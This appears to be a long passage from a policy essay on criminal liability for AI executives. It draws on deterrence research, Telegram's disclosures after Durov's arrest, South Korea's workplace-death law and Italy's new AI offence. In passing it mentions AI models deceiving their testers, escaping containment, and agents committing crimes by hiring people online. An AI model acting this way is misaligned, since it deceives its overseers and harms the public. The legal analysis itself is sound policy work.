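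Official records have the opposite bias, however. They contain only discovered offences. If an agency doubles its inspections, it may record more violations even as companies commit fewer. Self-reports at least show what managers believe about the risk, and a threat can deter them only through those beliefs.

London Economics also ran an experiment in which people responsible for compliance chose whether to join a cartel. They were less likely to join when the chance of detection was high, the penalty was large or the gain was small, though none of the penalties involved prison. Some also held back because they disliked risk or did not want to impose costs on other people. The 93 participants were volunteers from a survey of 809 (Damgaard, Duke and colleagues, 2012), and people who volunteer for an experiment about compliance may be unusually law-abiding.

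### Certainty and severity

A legislature can strengthen the threat of prison by lengthening the sentence or by making conviction more likely. Under the economists' formula, which multiplies the sentence by the chance of conviction, a one-year sentence with a 30% chance of conviction is a greater threat than a 20-year sentence with a 1% chance, because the expected time in prison is about 16 weeks rather than about 10.

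Longer sentences can also make conviction less likely, because laws that carry them usually require prosecutors to prove greater fault. The Sanders–Casar bill would set a maximum of 20 years, but an executive who doesn't expect to be prosecuted has little reason to care whether the maximum is two years or 20.

The research on inspections also suggests that the likelihood of being caught matters. Regulatory policy, which did best of the single interventions in the 2016 analysis, consists largely of measures that make discovery more likely, and Braithwaite thinks extra inspections were particularly important. But inspectors also explain the rules and point out problems, so some of their effect may come from teaching.

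American cartel enforcement provides evidence of how companies actually behave. In 1993 the Justice Department introduced a new leniency programme for companies that confessed to a cartel, which gave every member a reason to worry that another would confess first. According to the UK government review, the economist Nathan Miller found that prosecutions rose at first and then fell below their earlier level. He inferred that the authorities were catching more cartels and that fewer were forming. The programme worked by making exposure more likely and did not require longer sentences.

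Executives respond to the chance of punishment they perceive, which may differ from the real one. *How to Punish a Corporation*, an article on deterrence research, reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of being caught, although it warns that this work concerns street crime and may not apply to companies. Executives do have some reason to expect to avoid punishment. When American prosecutors make a leniency agreement with a company, they prosecute individuals in only 27% of cases, according to *Jobs and Punishment*, a study of public attitudes to white-collar crime. No Boeing officer was convicted over the fraud conspiracy involving the company's 737 MAX airliner.

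### Telegram after the arrest of its founder

On 24 August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, founder and chief executive of the messaging app Telegram. Prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes users committed through the app, including drug trafficking and the spread of child sexual abuse material. The police had been angry for years that Telegram ignored their requests for information.

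The authorities released Durov several days later. Within a month of the arrest, he announced that Telegram would give users' IP addresses and phone numbers to authorities that made valid legal requests (Fortune, 2024). He said the company had changed its terms of service to deter criminals.

Telegram's own figures show a sharp rise in disclosures to authorities in late 2024. In the first nine months of the year, it answered 14 American requests covering 108 users. 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* reports full-year totals of 900 requests and 2,253 users, so Telegram answered 886 of those requests in the last three months. Gizmodo's *After Founder’s Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users* reports that in France the company disclosed data on 54 users in the first half of the year, 632 in the third quarter and 1,386 in the fourth.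 More than 98% of the British requests it answered that year were in the fourth quarter.

The increase lasted at least into the following year. Telegram disclosed data on 22,777 users in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 5,826 in the same quarter of 2024, according to 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users*. These totals omit many countries. Telegram shows each user only the figures for that user's own country, so volunteers have to collect them one country at a time, as SecurityWeek explains.

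An increase in police requests could account for part of the rise. The figures count only the requests that Telegram answered, so they do not show what share it granted. After Durov announced that the company would cooperate, police forces that had given up on Telegram had a reason to send requests. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, may also have contributed by requiring platforms to name a contact point for authorities, although this would not explain the jump in the United States.

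Telegram was sharing user data with authorities before the arrest, and had been since 2018, Haqshanas writes in *Telegram Complies with More US Requests for User Data Following CEO's Arrest*. It answered about 7,000 requests from India in the first nine months of 2024 and 7,649 in the last three, so the rate roughly tripled, but it was already high.

The arrest still looks like the main cause. Telegram changed its policy within weeks, and disclosures then rose steeply in several countries that had received almost none. If police sent more requests because of the new policy, the arrest indirectly caused those too.

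A law threatening prison might not have had the same effect. The maximum sentence was the same before and after Durov's arrest, and it had not persuaded him to cooperate. The arrest raised his estimate of the chance of conviction and gave him a reason to please the people who would decide what happened next. Their demands were also easy to meet. The police wanted specific data that Telegram already held, and Durov could change the policy himself, whereas an AI executive told to make a model safe may not know how.

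Giving the police more data also does not necessarily reduce crime on the app, and some of Telegram's users will regard the disclosures as a harm. Durov has not been convicted. In July 2026 French investigators questioned him for a fourth time, for more than six hours, according to the Russian station Govorit Moskva's *Pavel Durov Spent More Than Six Hours Under Questioning in a Paris Court*. His lawyers said the authorities had produced no evidence against him. The investigation was still open at the end of that month, when his lawyer declined to discuss its progress with RIA Novosti (2026). A prosecutor can evidently change a company's conduct long before a trial, which is useful if the accusation is sound but dangerous otherwise.

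### Would AI executives respond?

An executive can respond sensibly to a criminal law only if they know what it forbids. Competition law is far older than any AI rule, yet the businesses that London Economics surveyed blamed breaches of it mainly on ignorance. Only about half of the large companies described themselves as fairly or very knowledgeable about its basics.

A Dutch survey in the UK government review suggests that uncertainty about the law can deter useful agreements. Advisers recalled 423 cases in which a client was considering something clearly anti-competitive, and the client dropped the plan in 60% of them. In another 879 cases, the client was unsure whether the plan was legal. Clients dropped 32% of these plans and modified 39%. In 106 of the 879 cases (12%), the advisers thought the law had deterred agreements that would have been good for competition. These figures rely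 on the advisers' memories and cover competition law as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of prison. But AI developers would mostly be in the position of the unsure clients, because nobody has settled what counts as adequate care. A legislature could make the law clearer by forbidding specific acts, such as testing a hacking agent on a machine connected to the internet.

The threat of prison deters executives only if they also expect to be caught. A disaster that killed hundreds of people would bring an investigation, but near misses are much easier to overlook, and OpenAI and Anthropic both overlooked them at first. Prosecutors are unlikely to learn of an escape that the company missed or did not disclose. Inspectors with access to test environments and records would raise the chance of discovery far more than longer sentences would.

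Finally, the executive has to be able to act. A chief executive can delay a launch, while an engineer can often only object to it. But the chief executive answers to investors who see competitors moving ahead, and a board might replace someone who hesitates with someone less worried about prison. This pressure is weaker if the same rule binds every competitor and they all expect the authorities to enforce it, because a company that waits then falls less far behind. Durov gave up little by cooperating with the police, since Telegram's rivals were, if anything, already more cooperative, but the head of an AI company who delays a model alone may fall far behind competitors.

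Competition law and Telegram provide only indirect evidence of how people who run dangerous operations would respond to the risk of prison. South Korea provides a closer test, because executives there have faced possible prison sentences over fatal accidents at work since 2022.

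## Did South Korea's law on executive liability make workplaces safer?

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, the head of a business can go to prison if a worker dies because the business neglected safety. The Act applied to larger employers two years before smaller ones, so researchers can compare the two groups. They have found no clear fall in deaths that they can attribute to the Act. Deaths dropped sharply in 2026, when the government had stepped up inspections but the Act had not changed.

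### What the Act punishes

The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) places duties on the "responsible managing officer", as the Korea Legislation Research Institute translates the term. This is either the person who represents the business and has general authority over it, usually the chief executive, or someone with equivalent responsibility for safety. The officer must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent past accidents from recurring, obey government correction orders, and take the managerial steps needed to comply with other safety laws. These duties extend to a contractor's workers if the company actually controls the place or equipment they use. At trial, a court therefore looks mainly at whether the officer ran a working safety system, and less at whether the officer knew about a particular unguarded machine.

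Neglecting these duties becomes a crime under the Act only when it leads to a serious accident. That means at least one death, two injuries in the same accident that each need six months of treatment, or three cases of certain occupational diseases from the same hazard within a year. After a death, the officer faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), or both. After injuries or disease, the maximum prison term is seven years. The company can also be fined up to 5 billion won, unless it supervised its officers properly.

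Another chapter of the law sets similar duties and penalties for people whose companies make defective products that kill someone. The law defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which would probably include a robot but not an AI model that people use over the internet.

The Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with 50 or more employees and on 27 January 2024 for those with 5 to 49, as Noh and Suh (2023) explain in *The Korean Serious Accidents Punishment Act*. In construction, the dividing line was a project cost of 5 billion won. Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt from the rules on workplace accidents.

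### Comparing large and small employers

Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* (2026), used the staggered start to estimate the Act's effect on accident rates, with national statistics for 2017 to 2023. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the accident rate among employers the Act covered and subtracts the change among those it did not yet cover. If deaths per 100,000 workers fell by 0.5 among covered employers and by 0.3 among the others, for example, the method would attribute the 0.2 difference to the Act. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the Act.

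The researchers found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. Rates of occupational disease did fall significantly in construction, which they regard as an early improvement in prevention. That finding deserves little weight because many occupational diseases take years to develop, so better management in 2022 could have prevented few of them by 2023. The recorded rate also depends on how many workers file claims, and testing several outcomes in several industries can produce an occasional significant result by chance.

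The failure to find an effect on deaths is weaker evidence against the Act than it appears, because the Act initially excluded workplaces with fewer than 50 workers. Those workplaces had about 80% of accidental deaths in 2020 to 2022, according to the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions' *Opinion Opposing a Longer Grace Period for Workplaces with Fewer Than 50 Workers* (2023). South Korea had 828 accidental deaths at work in 2021, so the employers covered at first would have had about 165 a year. If the Act had prevented a tenth of those, it would have saved about 17 lives a year. But a yearly total of about 165 deaths typically varies by about 13 through chance, so such an effect could easily go undetected in two years of data. Park and colleagues call for longer monitoring.

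The comparison group may also have reacted to the Act. Small employers knew from 2021 that the Act was due to cover them in 2024. If some of them installed guard rails early, any resulting improvement in safety would make the Act's effect look smaller than it was.

### The fall among small employers

In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, reviewed the Act's first three years. According to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*, the review found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. The Act did not apply to those workplaces until January 2024, so their bosses could not be prosecuted under it for about two of the three years.

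Supporters of the Act can argue that deaths fell at small firms because employers were preparing for it. That is plausible, but those employers had some reason to doubt that the deadline would hold, since in late 2023 the union confederation was still fighting a proposal to postpone it. Other changes affecting small firms, such as in the amount of building work, could also explain the fall. And preparation would not explain why deaths did not clearly fall at larger firms, whose executives had been liable from the start.

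### Convictions without prison

Few executives have gone to prison under the Act. The Research Service examined all 1,252 cases and found that 917 of them, or 73%, were still unresolved. In the decided cases, courts acquitted 10.7% of defendants, compared with 3.1% in ordinary criminal cases. Judges suspended 85.7% of prison sentences, compared with the usual 36.5% in criminal cases. Offenders with suspended sentences stay free unless they break the law again or violate the court's conditions.

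More recent court records show the same leniency. Jang (2026), in *Nine in Ten Get Suspended Sentences Even When Someone Dies*, reports that trial courts had sentenced 107 people to prison under the Act by June 2026 and suspended the sentence for 98 of them. Only five of the 16 district courts that had decided such cases had sent anyone to prison. The Daegu court had imposed the most prison sentences, 18, and suspended them all. Of 85 managers whose convictions were final, three had gone to prison. The companies' fines averaged 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum.

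Of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, only one went to prison, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026). About two years after the Act took effect, a lawyer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences* attributed the high rate of suspended sentences to serious cases taking longer to try. The later sentences have not supported that explanation so far.

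Repeated deaths do not guarantee that an executive goes to prison either. Five workers have died at a SeAH Besteel steel plant in Gunsan since the Act took effect, four of them within ten months. On 24 November 2026 a court gave the company's former chief executive a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years, as Kim Dong-wook (2026) reports in *Former SeAH Besteel Chief Gets Suspended Sentence*.

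A small employer would be unlikely to go to prison even if judges were much tougher. At a briefing, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (2023) cited an estimate that a small or medium-sized firm has between a 0.01% and a 0.3% chance of a fatal accident. Nine of 1,252 cases, or about 0.7%, led to prison terms. If the 0.3% figure is an annual risk, the employer's chance of going to prison in a given year would be about 1 in 46,000. If judges had never suspended a sentence, it would have been about 1 in 3,900. These figures are rough, because most of the cases were unresolved when the Research Service counted them and more have begun since. A careless employer also runs a higher risk than the average one. Still, the risk for small employers is low enough that harsher sentencing would matter most at large companies, where deaths are common enough for an executive to expect one.

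Sentences in South Korea may become harsher. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered a draft guideline with a basic range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident and up to 15 years in aggravated cases. The commission had not set a date for adopting the guideline.

### Safety spending and paperwork

An executive can lower the risk of conviction by preventing accidents or by preparing a good defence. The Act encourages both, because the main duty it imposes is to establish and run a safety management system, and much of the proof that such a system exists is paperwork. A signed hazard assessment may exist even if nobody inspected the workplace. The labour ministry's review of 81 workplaces with final convictions found failures in hazard checks and in safety managers' duties, so companies' lawyers know which records to put in order first.

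Edaily's *Companies Change as Punishment of CEOs Grows* (2026) reports that many companies spent more on lawyers and compensation than on prevention. But as the legal risk and the costs of accidents grew, it says, companies began investing more in prevention, and safety budgets rose faster than research budgets. This is some evidence that the Act got executives' attention, but poor evidence that workplaces became safer, because a safety budget can pay for consultants and paperwork as well as scaffolding.

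Even executives who sincerely try to prevent accidents may fail. Park and Hahn (2024) used game theory in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* to show that heavier liability for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends on how much control executives have over workers. A chief executive can pay for harnesses, for example, but cannot check that every worker on every roof is wearing one.

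### The drop in 2026

The rate of workplace deaths had been falling long before the Act. It fell from 15.56 accidental deaths per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, according to Kang's *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (2022). Any fall since 2022 has to be compared with that trend.

The labour ministry has published a separate count since 2022, covering deaths that its inspectors investigate. For the first nine months of each year, Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives these totals:

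| Year | Deaths, January to September |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 |
| 2023 | 459 |
| 2024 | 443 |
| 2025 | 457 |
| 2026 | 366 |

Deaths fell by about 3.6% a year from 2022 to 2025 on the newer count, and by about 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2021 on the older one. The two counts differ, but the comparison gives little sign that the trend changed when the Act took effect. The newer count also begins that year, so it has no earlier figures for a baseline. In 2024, the first year in which small employers were liable, deaths fell by only 16, and they rose again in 2025.

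The 20% drop in 2026 is much larger. Deaths decreased by about a fifth both at workplaces with more than 50 employees and at those with fewer. Construction accounted for most of the improvement, with deaths down from 210 to 150, and fatal falls decreased by 38%. Manufacturing deaths rose, partly because a factory fire in March killed 14 people.

Stricter enforcement is the most likely cause of the fall in deaths. In 2025 President Lee Jae-myung said that a series of deaths at the builder POSCO E&C were, to put it very harshly, murder in legal terms. He declared a "war on industrial accidents", and the ministry tightened inspections and safety rules. News Tomato's *Industrial Accident Deaths Below 400 for the First Time* (2026) credits this campaign for the fall. Neither news report rules out other causes, such as less construction work, and a one-year improvement may not last. Still, the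 timing fits evidence from corporate crime research that inspections deter better than heavier punishment alone.

On 1 October 2026, parliament amended a separate safety law to allow fines of up to 5% of a company's operating profit if its violations kill three or more workers within a year. Kim Min-ji (2026), in *Safety Act Amendment Passes with Fines of Up to 5% of Operating Profit*, reports that the amendment also created rewards for people who report violations. Opponents said the fines could bankrupt companies and leave workers without jobs. The fines will apply from the end of April 2027, according to Lee Tae-hyung (2026), in *Fines of 5% of Operating Profit for Workplaces with Three Deaths in a Year*.

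### Was the threat useless or just not believed?

Critics can say that South Korea threatened executives with prison and deaths did not clearly fall. Defenders can answer that the country never really tried it, because judges suspended nearly every sentence. The defenders have a good case when it comes to large companies, where an executive who followed the news would have learned that a fatal accident probably means a slow investigation and a suspended sentence. The Act's one-year minimum changes little when judges can suspend the term or impose a fine instead.

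Uruguay passed a similar law, which made it a crime for employers to violate workplace safety rules. *Labor law and workplace injuries* (2026) tested for a sudden change in reported injuries when the law took effect. It finds that they fell by 23%, although courts convicted only two employers, and attributes the fall to deterrence. If the law did deter violations with so few convictions, a lack of prison sentences cannot fully explain South Korea's results.

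One weakness of the Uruguayan result is that frightened employers might stop reporting injuries instead of preventing them. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* notes that many Korean workplaces avoid reporting injuries, often to escape punishment and keep insurance costs down. Deaths are harder to hide, and the Korean Act has shown no clear effect on them. The method used in Uruguay also cannot easily separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time.

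If the Uruguayan fall is real, the two countries' results may differ because their laws punish different things. A Uruguayan employer could commit the crime by breaking a safety rule, which an inspector can discover on any working day. A Korean employer who breaks the same kind of rule cannot be punished under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act unless someone is seriously hurt.

The Korean record is therefore strong evidence against expecting deaths to fall quickly just because a statute sets a severe penalty. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a law that courts enforce, and it does not rule out a modest benefit from the Act in its current form.

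### Lessons for AI

The most useful part of the Act for AI lawmakers is how it assigns responsibility. Prosecutors can ask whether the top executive funded and ran a proper safety system, without having to identify which member of a large team made the mistake. This makes it harder for the executive to use ignorance of a particular hazard as a defence.

Korean employers can find out what their safety systems must achieve, because an older safety law sets detailed requirements for particular kinds of work. The union confederation cited those requirements in defending the Act. In November 2023 a court in Changwon rejected a company's argument that the Act was unconstitutionally vague. AI developers have no comparable rulebook, and they would learn little from a duty to have "a safety management system" about how to test a model that can deceive its testers. They would have even more reason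 than Korean employers to focus on documents, which they could at least be sure of producing.

Precautions at an AI company can also cost far more. A guard rail is cheap, and a builder who stops to install one loses almost nothing to competitors. In the invented example of the early AI launch, waiting cost the company $2 billion. If the threat of prison did not clearly reduce ordinary accidents in Korea, there is little reason to expect it to make AI executives accept a much more expensive delay.

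South Korea has several hundred workplace deaths a year, enough for inspectors to learn which machines and tasks kill workers, for judges to build up precedents, and for large construction companies to see whether their precautions are working. An AI company might operate for years without a disaster and still not know whether it had been careful or lucky. It is more like a small Korean employer, whose chance of a fatal accident is at most about 0.3%. The 0.2% risk in the invented launch is in the same range. If a disaster did happen, investigators would have to explain the behaviour of a system that its own developers may not understand, in a country with no experience of such trials. Even with far simpler evidence, South Korea left almost three-quarters of its cases unresolved.

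## Should the crime be the dangerous act or the harm that follows?

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act creates an outcome-based offence, which prosecutors cannot charge until a specified harm has happened, in this case a worker's death or serious harm to a worker. A conduct-based offence punishes a dangerous act or omission whether or not harm follows, as with drunk driving or an employer's breach of a safety rule in Uruguay. Conduct-based offences suit AI better because its worst disasters would be rare and enormous, but they work only if somebody checks what developers are doing.

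### Drafting the two kinds of offence

An outcome-based offence might apply to anyone whose gross negligence in developing or releasing an AI system causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from the Future of Life Institute's civil liability bill. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was grossly negligent and that the negligence caused harm on this scale.

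A legislature that preferred conduct-based offences could forbid executives to release a model when they know that the company has not completed the tests the law requires. It could also forbid them to lie to a regulator, or to keep running a system after a regulator has ordered a halt. The prosecutor would not have to prove any harm, but other law would have to specify the tests and give a regulator the power to ask questions and issue orders. There is still little law of this kind. Failing to report an incident, for example, can be a crime only if the law requires someone to report it. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who found that arguably none of the new American state AI statutes required anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face in July.

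Endangerment offences fall between the two. The prosecutor has to show that the defendant put people in real danger, but not that anyone was hurt. For example, driving at twice the speed limit on an empty road breaks a traffic rule, but doing it past a school as children are leaving also endangers them.

### From $60,000 to $20 million

The executive in the invented example gains $10 million from launching a model early and would pay $200 million to avoid prison. An offence that applies only after a disaster adds $60,000 to the expected penalty. Now suppose the law requires safety tests before release, and the executive can launch early only by skipping them. If skipping them carries a 10% chance of conviction, the expected penalty is $20 million (10% of $200 million). The executive waits, because that is twice the $10 million gain and more than 300 times the $60,000 penalty.

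Punishing the dangerous act rather than the harm raises the expected penalty only by making conviction more likely, because every launch before the required testing is finished breaks the rule, while hardly any end in disaster. It also deters executives who don't believe their model is dangerous, since they may still expect an inspection.

The 10% figure depends on inspection. Suppose an inspector who examines a launch has a 40% chance of noticing the missing tests, and prosecutors win half of the resulting cases.

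| Share of launches inspected | Chance of conviction | Expected penalty | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | $40 million | Waits |
| Half | 10% | $20 million | Waits |
| A quarter | 5% | $10 million | Could go either way |
| One in ten | 2% | $4 million | Launches early |

In one respect, these figures overstate how well the conduct-based offence deters, because legislatures usually set shorter sentences for breaking a safety rule than for killing people. If the executive would pay only $50 million to avoid the shorter sentence, even inspecting every launch would produce an expected penalty of $10 million, no more than the gain.

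Inspecting every AI launch is more realistic than inspecting every Korean building site, because few companies train the most capable models and a public release is hard to hide. Internal use, like OpenAI's test in July, is much easier to miss unless the regulator has access to the company's systems.

The company could also try to buy the executive's cooperation with, say, an extra $15 million in pay. Under an outcome-based offence, nobody has committed a crime at launch, so the bonus looks like ordinary pay. But if skipping a compulsory test is itself a crime, directors who knowingly pay an executive to skip it risk conviction as accomplices.

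None of this helps unless the tests are useful. In the example, waiting halves the chance of disaster because the company does valuable safety work in the meantime. If the required tests revealed nothing useful, the executive would obey the law without reducing the danger.

### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offence

Slabe's proposal of August 2026 is outcome-based, but the trial would mostly concern the company's conduct. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only internally. It would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The court would then convict unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent its system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

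Slabe bases his proposed offence on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, if someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it has the evidence, and he describes his offence as essentially negligence with the burden reversed. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw an AI model or run a compliance programme under supervision.

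Mihailis Diamantis has proposed the simpler fix of treating a company's AI system as its employee, so that the company is responsible for what the system does. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. Prosecutors would also still have to show that the system's behaviour met the elements of an existing crime, including the mental element. Diamantis would let courts infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe thinks such a pattern may be hard to prove.

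Slabe does not say how high the threshold of harm should be. He wants a criminal court to be able to judge the precautions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta took before their recent incidents, which requires a low threshold because the damage was contained. If the threshold were 100 deaths, his offence would not cover near misses. One of his own precedents avoids this problem by criminalising the conduct itself. Congress has made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, and TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024 centred on that failure.

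His offence applies only to companies, and a legislature could not simply extend it to individuals. The argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the defendant has the evidence, but a chief executive dismissed after a disaster may no longer have access to the company's records, and a junior engineer may never have seen most of them. It would be unfair to imprison such people for failing to prove that they had been careful.

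A version for individuals would first have to identify who was responsible, as the Korean Act does with its "responsible managing officer". It would also need an exception for people who had no power to prevent the harm, like the defence that the US Supreme Court allows officers in food and drug cases. Finally, the prosecutor would have to prove at least gross negligence, which would remove much of what makes Slabe's offence easy to prosecute. A possible compromise is to require defendants to produce some evidence that they took reasonable precautions, which the prosecutor would then have to disprove.

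### Italy's endangerment offence

In *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025), or Law 132, Italy's parliament instructed the government to create endangerment offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The offences would cover both intentional and negligent failures, but only those that create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. Parliament also told the government to consider how much control the accused actually had over the system.

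The government did this in Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. Rinaldini explains in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a commentary based mainly on the draft, that the article comes directly after an older crime of deliberately omitting precautions against workplace accidents. Under the new article, people who design, train, produce, market or professionally use high-risk AI systems commit a crime if they omit technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions, or necessary human oversight, and a concrete danger results.

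The penalty for an intentional omission is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to state security. In the draft that Rinaldini describes, the higher range also applied to danger to the public. For gross negligence, the sentence is a sixth to a third shorter. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten in more serious cases.

Companies face fines and can lose licences or public contracts, though courts cannot shut them down. A company can be liable even if nobody can identify the individual who committed the crime, which Rinaldini considers particularly relevant to AI because so many people contribute to a system. The crime must be in the company's interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or reaching the market sooner can count as an advantage, according to Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*,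 so the early launch in the invented example would qualify.

The Italian offence might still miss the executive in that example, because the EU's AI Act defines high-risk systems largely by their use. The category includes safety components in certain regulated products and AI for purposes such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. Rinaldini notes that an ordinary industrial company could be covered if it uses AI to screen job applicants. A company testing a hacking agent on its own computers probably would not be covered.

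Requiring proof of concrete danger also works poorly for unlikely catastrophes. The early launch adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster. That is a terrible risk to impose on the public, but a judge used to cases about unguarded machinery might not call it a concrete danger. If prosecutors could prove concrete danger in only a quarter of the cases where they could prove that someone skipped the tests, the chance of conviction would fall from 10% to 2.5% and the expected penalty from $20 million to $5 million. The executive would then launch early.

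Italy may also lack inspectors. Law 132 provides for unannounced inspections of high-risk systems, but requires public bodies to carry out the government's instructions with their existing staff and money. The decree is too new for anyone to know whether it has made developers more careful.

### Crimes without fault

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for AI developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. Krook is worried about crimes for which nobody is clearly responsible. A user might give an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent might commit a crime in pursuing it, hiring people online to do the physical work, as agents can already do through the website RentAHuman. The workers may not know that they are helping with a crime, the user never asked for one, and the developer could not predict what the agent would do.

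Krook would also make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. For people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, he prefers offences that require intent.

If an offence applies only after a disaster, removing the need to prove fault would add little deterrence. Disasters are so rare that even certain conviction after one would not outweigh the executive's gain. Courts would also have to imprison people who had done everything right. Slabe thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had been careful would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. Rinaldini writes that strict liability in Italy would openly conflict with the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

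Slabe accepts strict liability for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. This is reasonable because a company can easily find out whether it has had an audit. But such offences normally carry modest penalties, which would not outweigh a $10 million gain. If a legislature wants to threaten executives with long prison terms for skipping tests, it should require proof that they knew the tests were being skipped.

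### Proving what caused the disaster

In an outcome-based case, a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the defendant's carelessness made any difference. In the invented example, two of every 1,000 early launches end in disaster, and waiting each time would have reduced that to one. So when a disaster follows an early launch, there is only a 50% chance that waiting would have prevented it, which is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Launching early would have to multiply the risk by ten to bring the figure to 90%.

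Investigators might do better than these averages if they could trace the disaster to a flaw that the skipped work would have found. That is hard with AI. Fragasso, in *La responsabilità penale del produttore di sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*, describes machine learning as "unpredictable by design" and questions whether criminal law's causal reasoning is compatible with algorithms that decide probabilistically. Several companies and dozens of employees may also have shaped the system. If so, the example's 30% chance of conviction after a disaster is probably too high.

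Slabe's offence avoids part of this problem. The prosecution has to show that the company's AI system caused or materially contributed to the harm, but not that better precautions would have prevented it. Italian prosecutors have to connect the missing safety measure to a danger, which is easier than connecting it to a death but still requires technical evidence. People who sue for damages in Italy have an easier task because the new decree presumes causation for them. An offence of skipping tests, lying or ignoring a halt order does not require proof of causation.

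### Luck and harmless rule-breaking

Critics object that conduct-based offences punish people who have hurt nobody. In the example, 998 of every 1,000 early launches end without a disaster, yet the law would treat all 1,000 executives as criminals. But drunk driving is a crime even though most drunk drivers get home safely, and each early launch imposes $5 billion of expected harm on other people. The objection is stronger when a company skips a test on an obviously harmless model. A legislature can reduce such cases by requiring tests only for the most capable models and reserving prison for people who knowingly break the rules. Italy goes further by requiring concrete danger, but as in the example, this can remove much of the deterrence.

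Outcome-based offences have a different fairness problem. Two executives might launch similar models early with the same information, yet only the one whose model causes a disaster would face prison, although neither had any control over the difference. Philosophers call this moral luck. Defenders of outcome-based offences can reply that criminal law generally punishes killing more severely than endangering, and that many people would find it intolerable to treat a launch that killed thousands like one that killed nobody. A disaster is also some evidence that the risk was greater than the executive claimed.

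A legislature could combine these views by making it a crime to skip the tests in every case and allowing a longer sentence if people die. Luck would then affect the length of the sentence but not whether the executive is guilty. Luck would also affect who is caught skipping tests, since an inspector may visit one company and not another, but a regulator can reduce that unfairness by inspecting more companies.

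### Standards that keep changing

Any offence that depends on "reasonable" or "suitable" precautions leaves developers unsure what the law requires, because experts have not settled how to make advanced AI safe. Before the Italian government had drafted its new crimes, Maiello (2025) raised doubts about how it might define them in *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo*. Decode39's *AI, Italy goes criminal* reports that when the cabinet approved the decree in August 2026, industry observers complained that companies could face prosecution before the AI Act's technical standards were ready. They saw a risk to compliance officers and developers as well as executives.

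Rinaldini shares some of this concern. Standards change quickly, and even the most diligent developer may be unable to foresee how a complex system will behave. She thinks punishing every technical error would in effect impose strict liability and drive the most cautious companies out of the market. She therefore considers the gross negligence requirement important, but hopes judges will not interpret it too broadly.

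The Italian government took that requirement from a 2017 law on medical negligence. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, judges could draw on medical cases when deciding how serious a failure was. They might consider the defendant's role, what testing the company had done and how novel the system was. This should protect a developer who made a choice on which competent experts disagreed. But AI development lacks the long-established standards that medicine has. Until courts have decided some cases, developers will know only roughly what the law requires, and the first defendants may not learn exactly what it required of them until they are tried.

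A list of compulsory tests would tell developers much more clearly what to do, but it could soon be out of date, because tests chosen for this year's models may miss the dangers of next year's. Developers would still obey the law by running the old tests, and might break it by replacing them with better ones. Parliament could let a regulator revise the list, but officials would then be deciding, perhaps several times a year, what could send someone to prison. Law 132 covers failures to update safety measures, which is meant to keep the duty current but brings back the uncertainty about which measures are good enough.

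The offences of lying to a regulator and ignoring a halt order are much less affected by changes in safety research. A developer does not need to know the latest testing methods to avoid lying, and a clear order specifies what to stop. Violations of an order are also easier to detect, because the regulator already knows which system to check. These two offences are therefore the easiest to justify, but they cover only part of the problem. A regulator cannot order a halt to a danger it has not noticed, and an executive who never ran a test can truthfully say that the company found nothing wrong.

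## Would developers avoid learning how dangerous their systems are?

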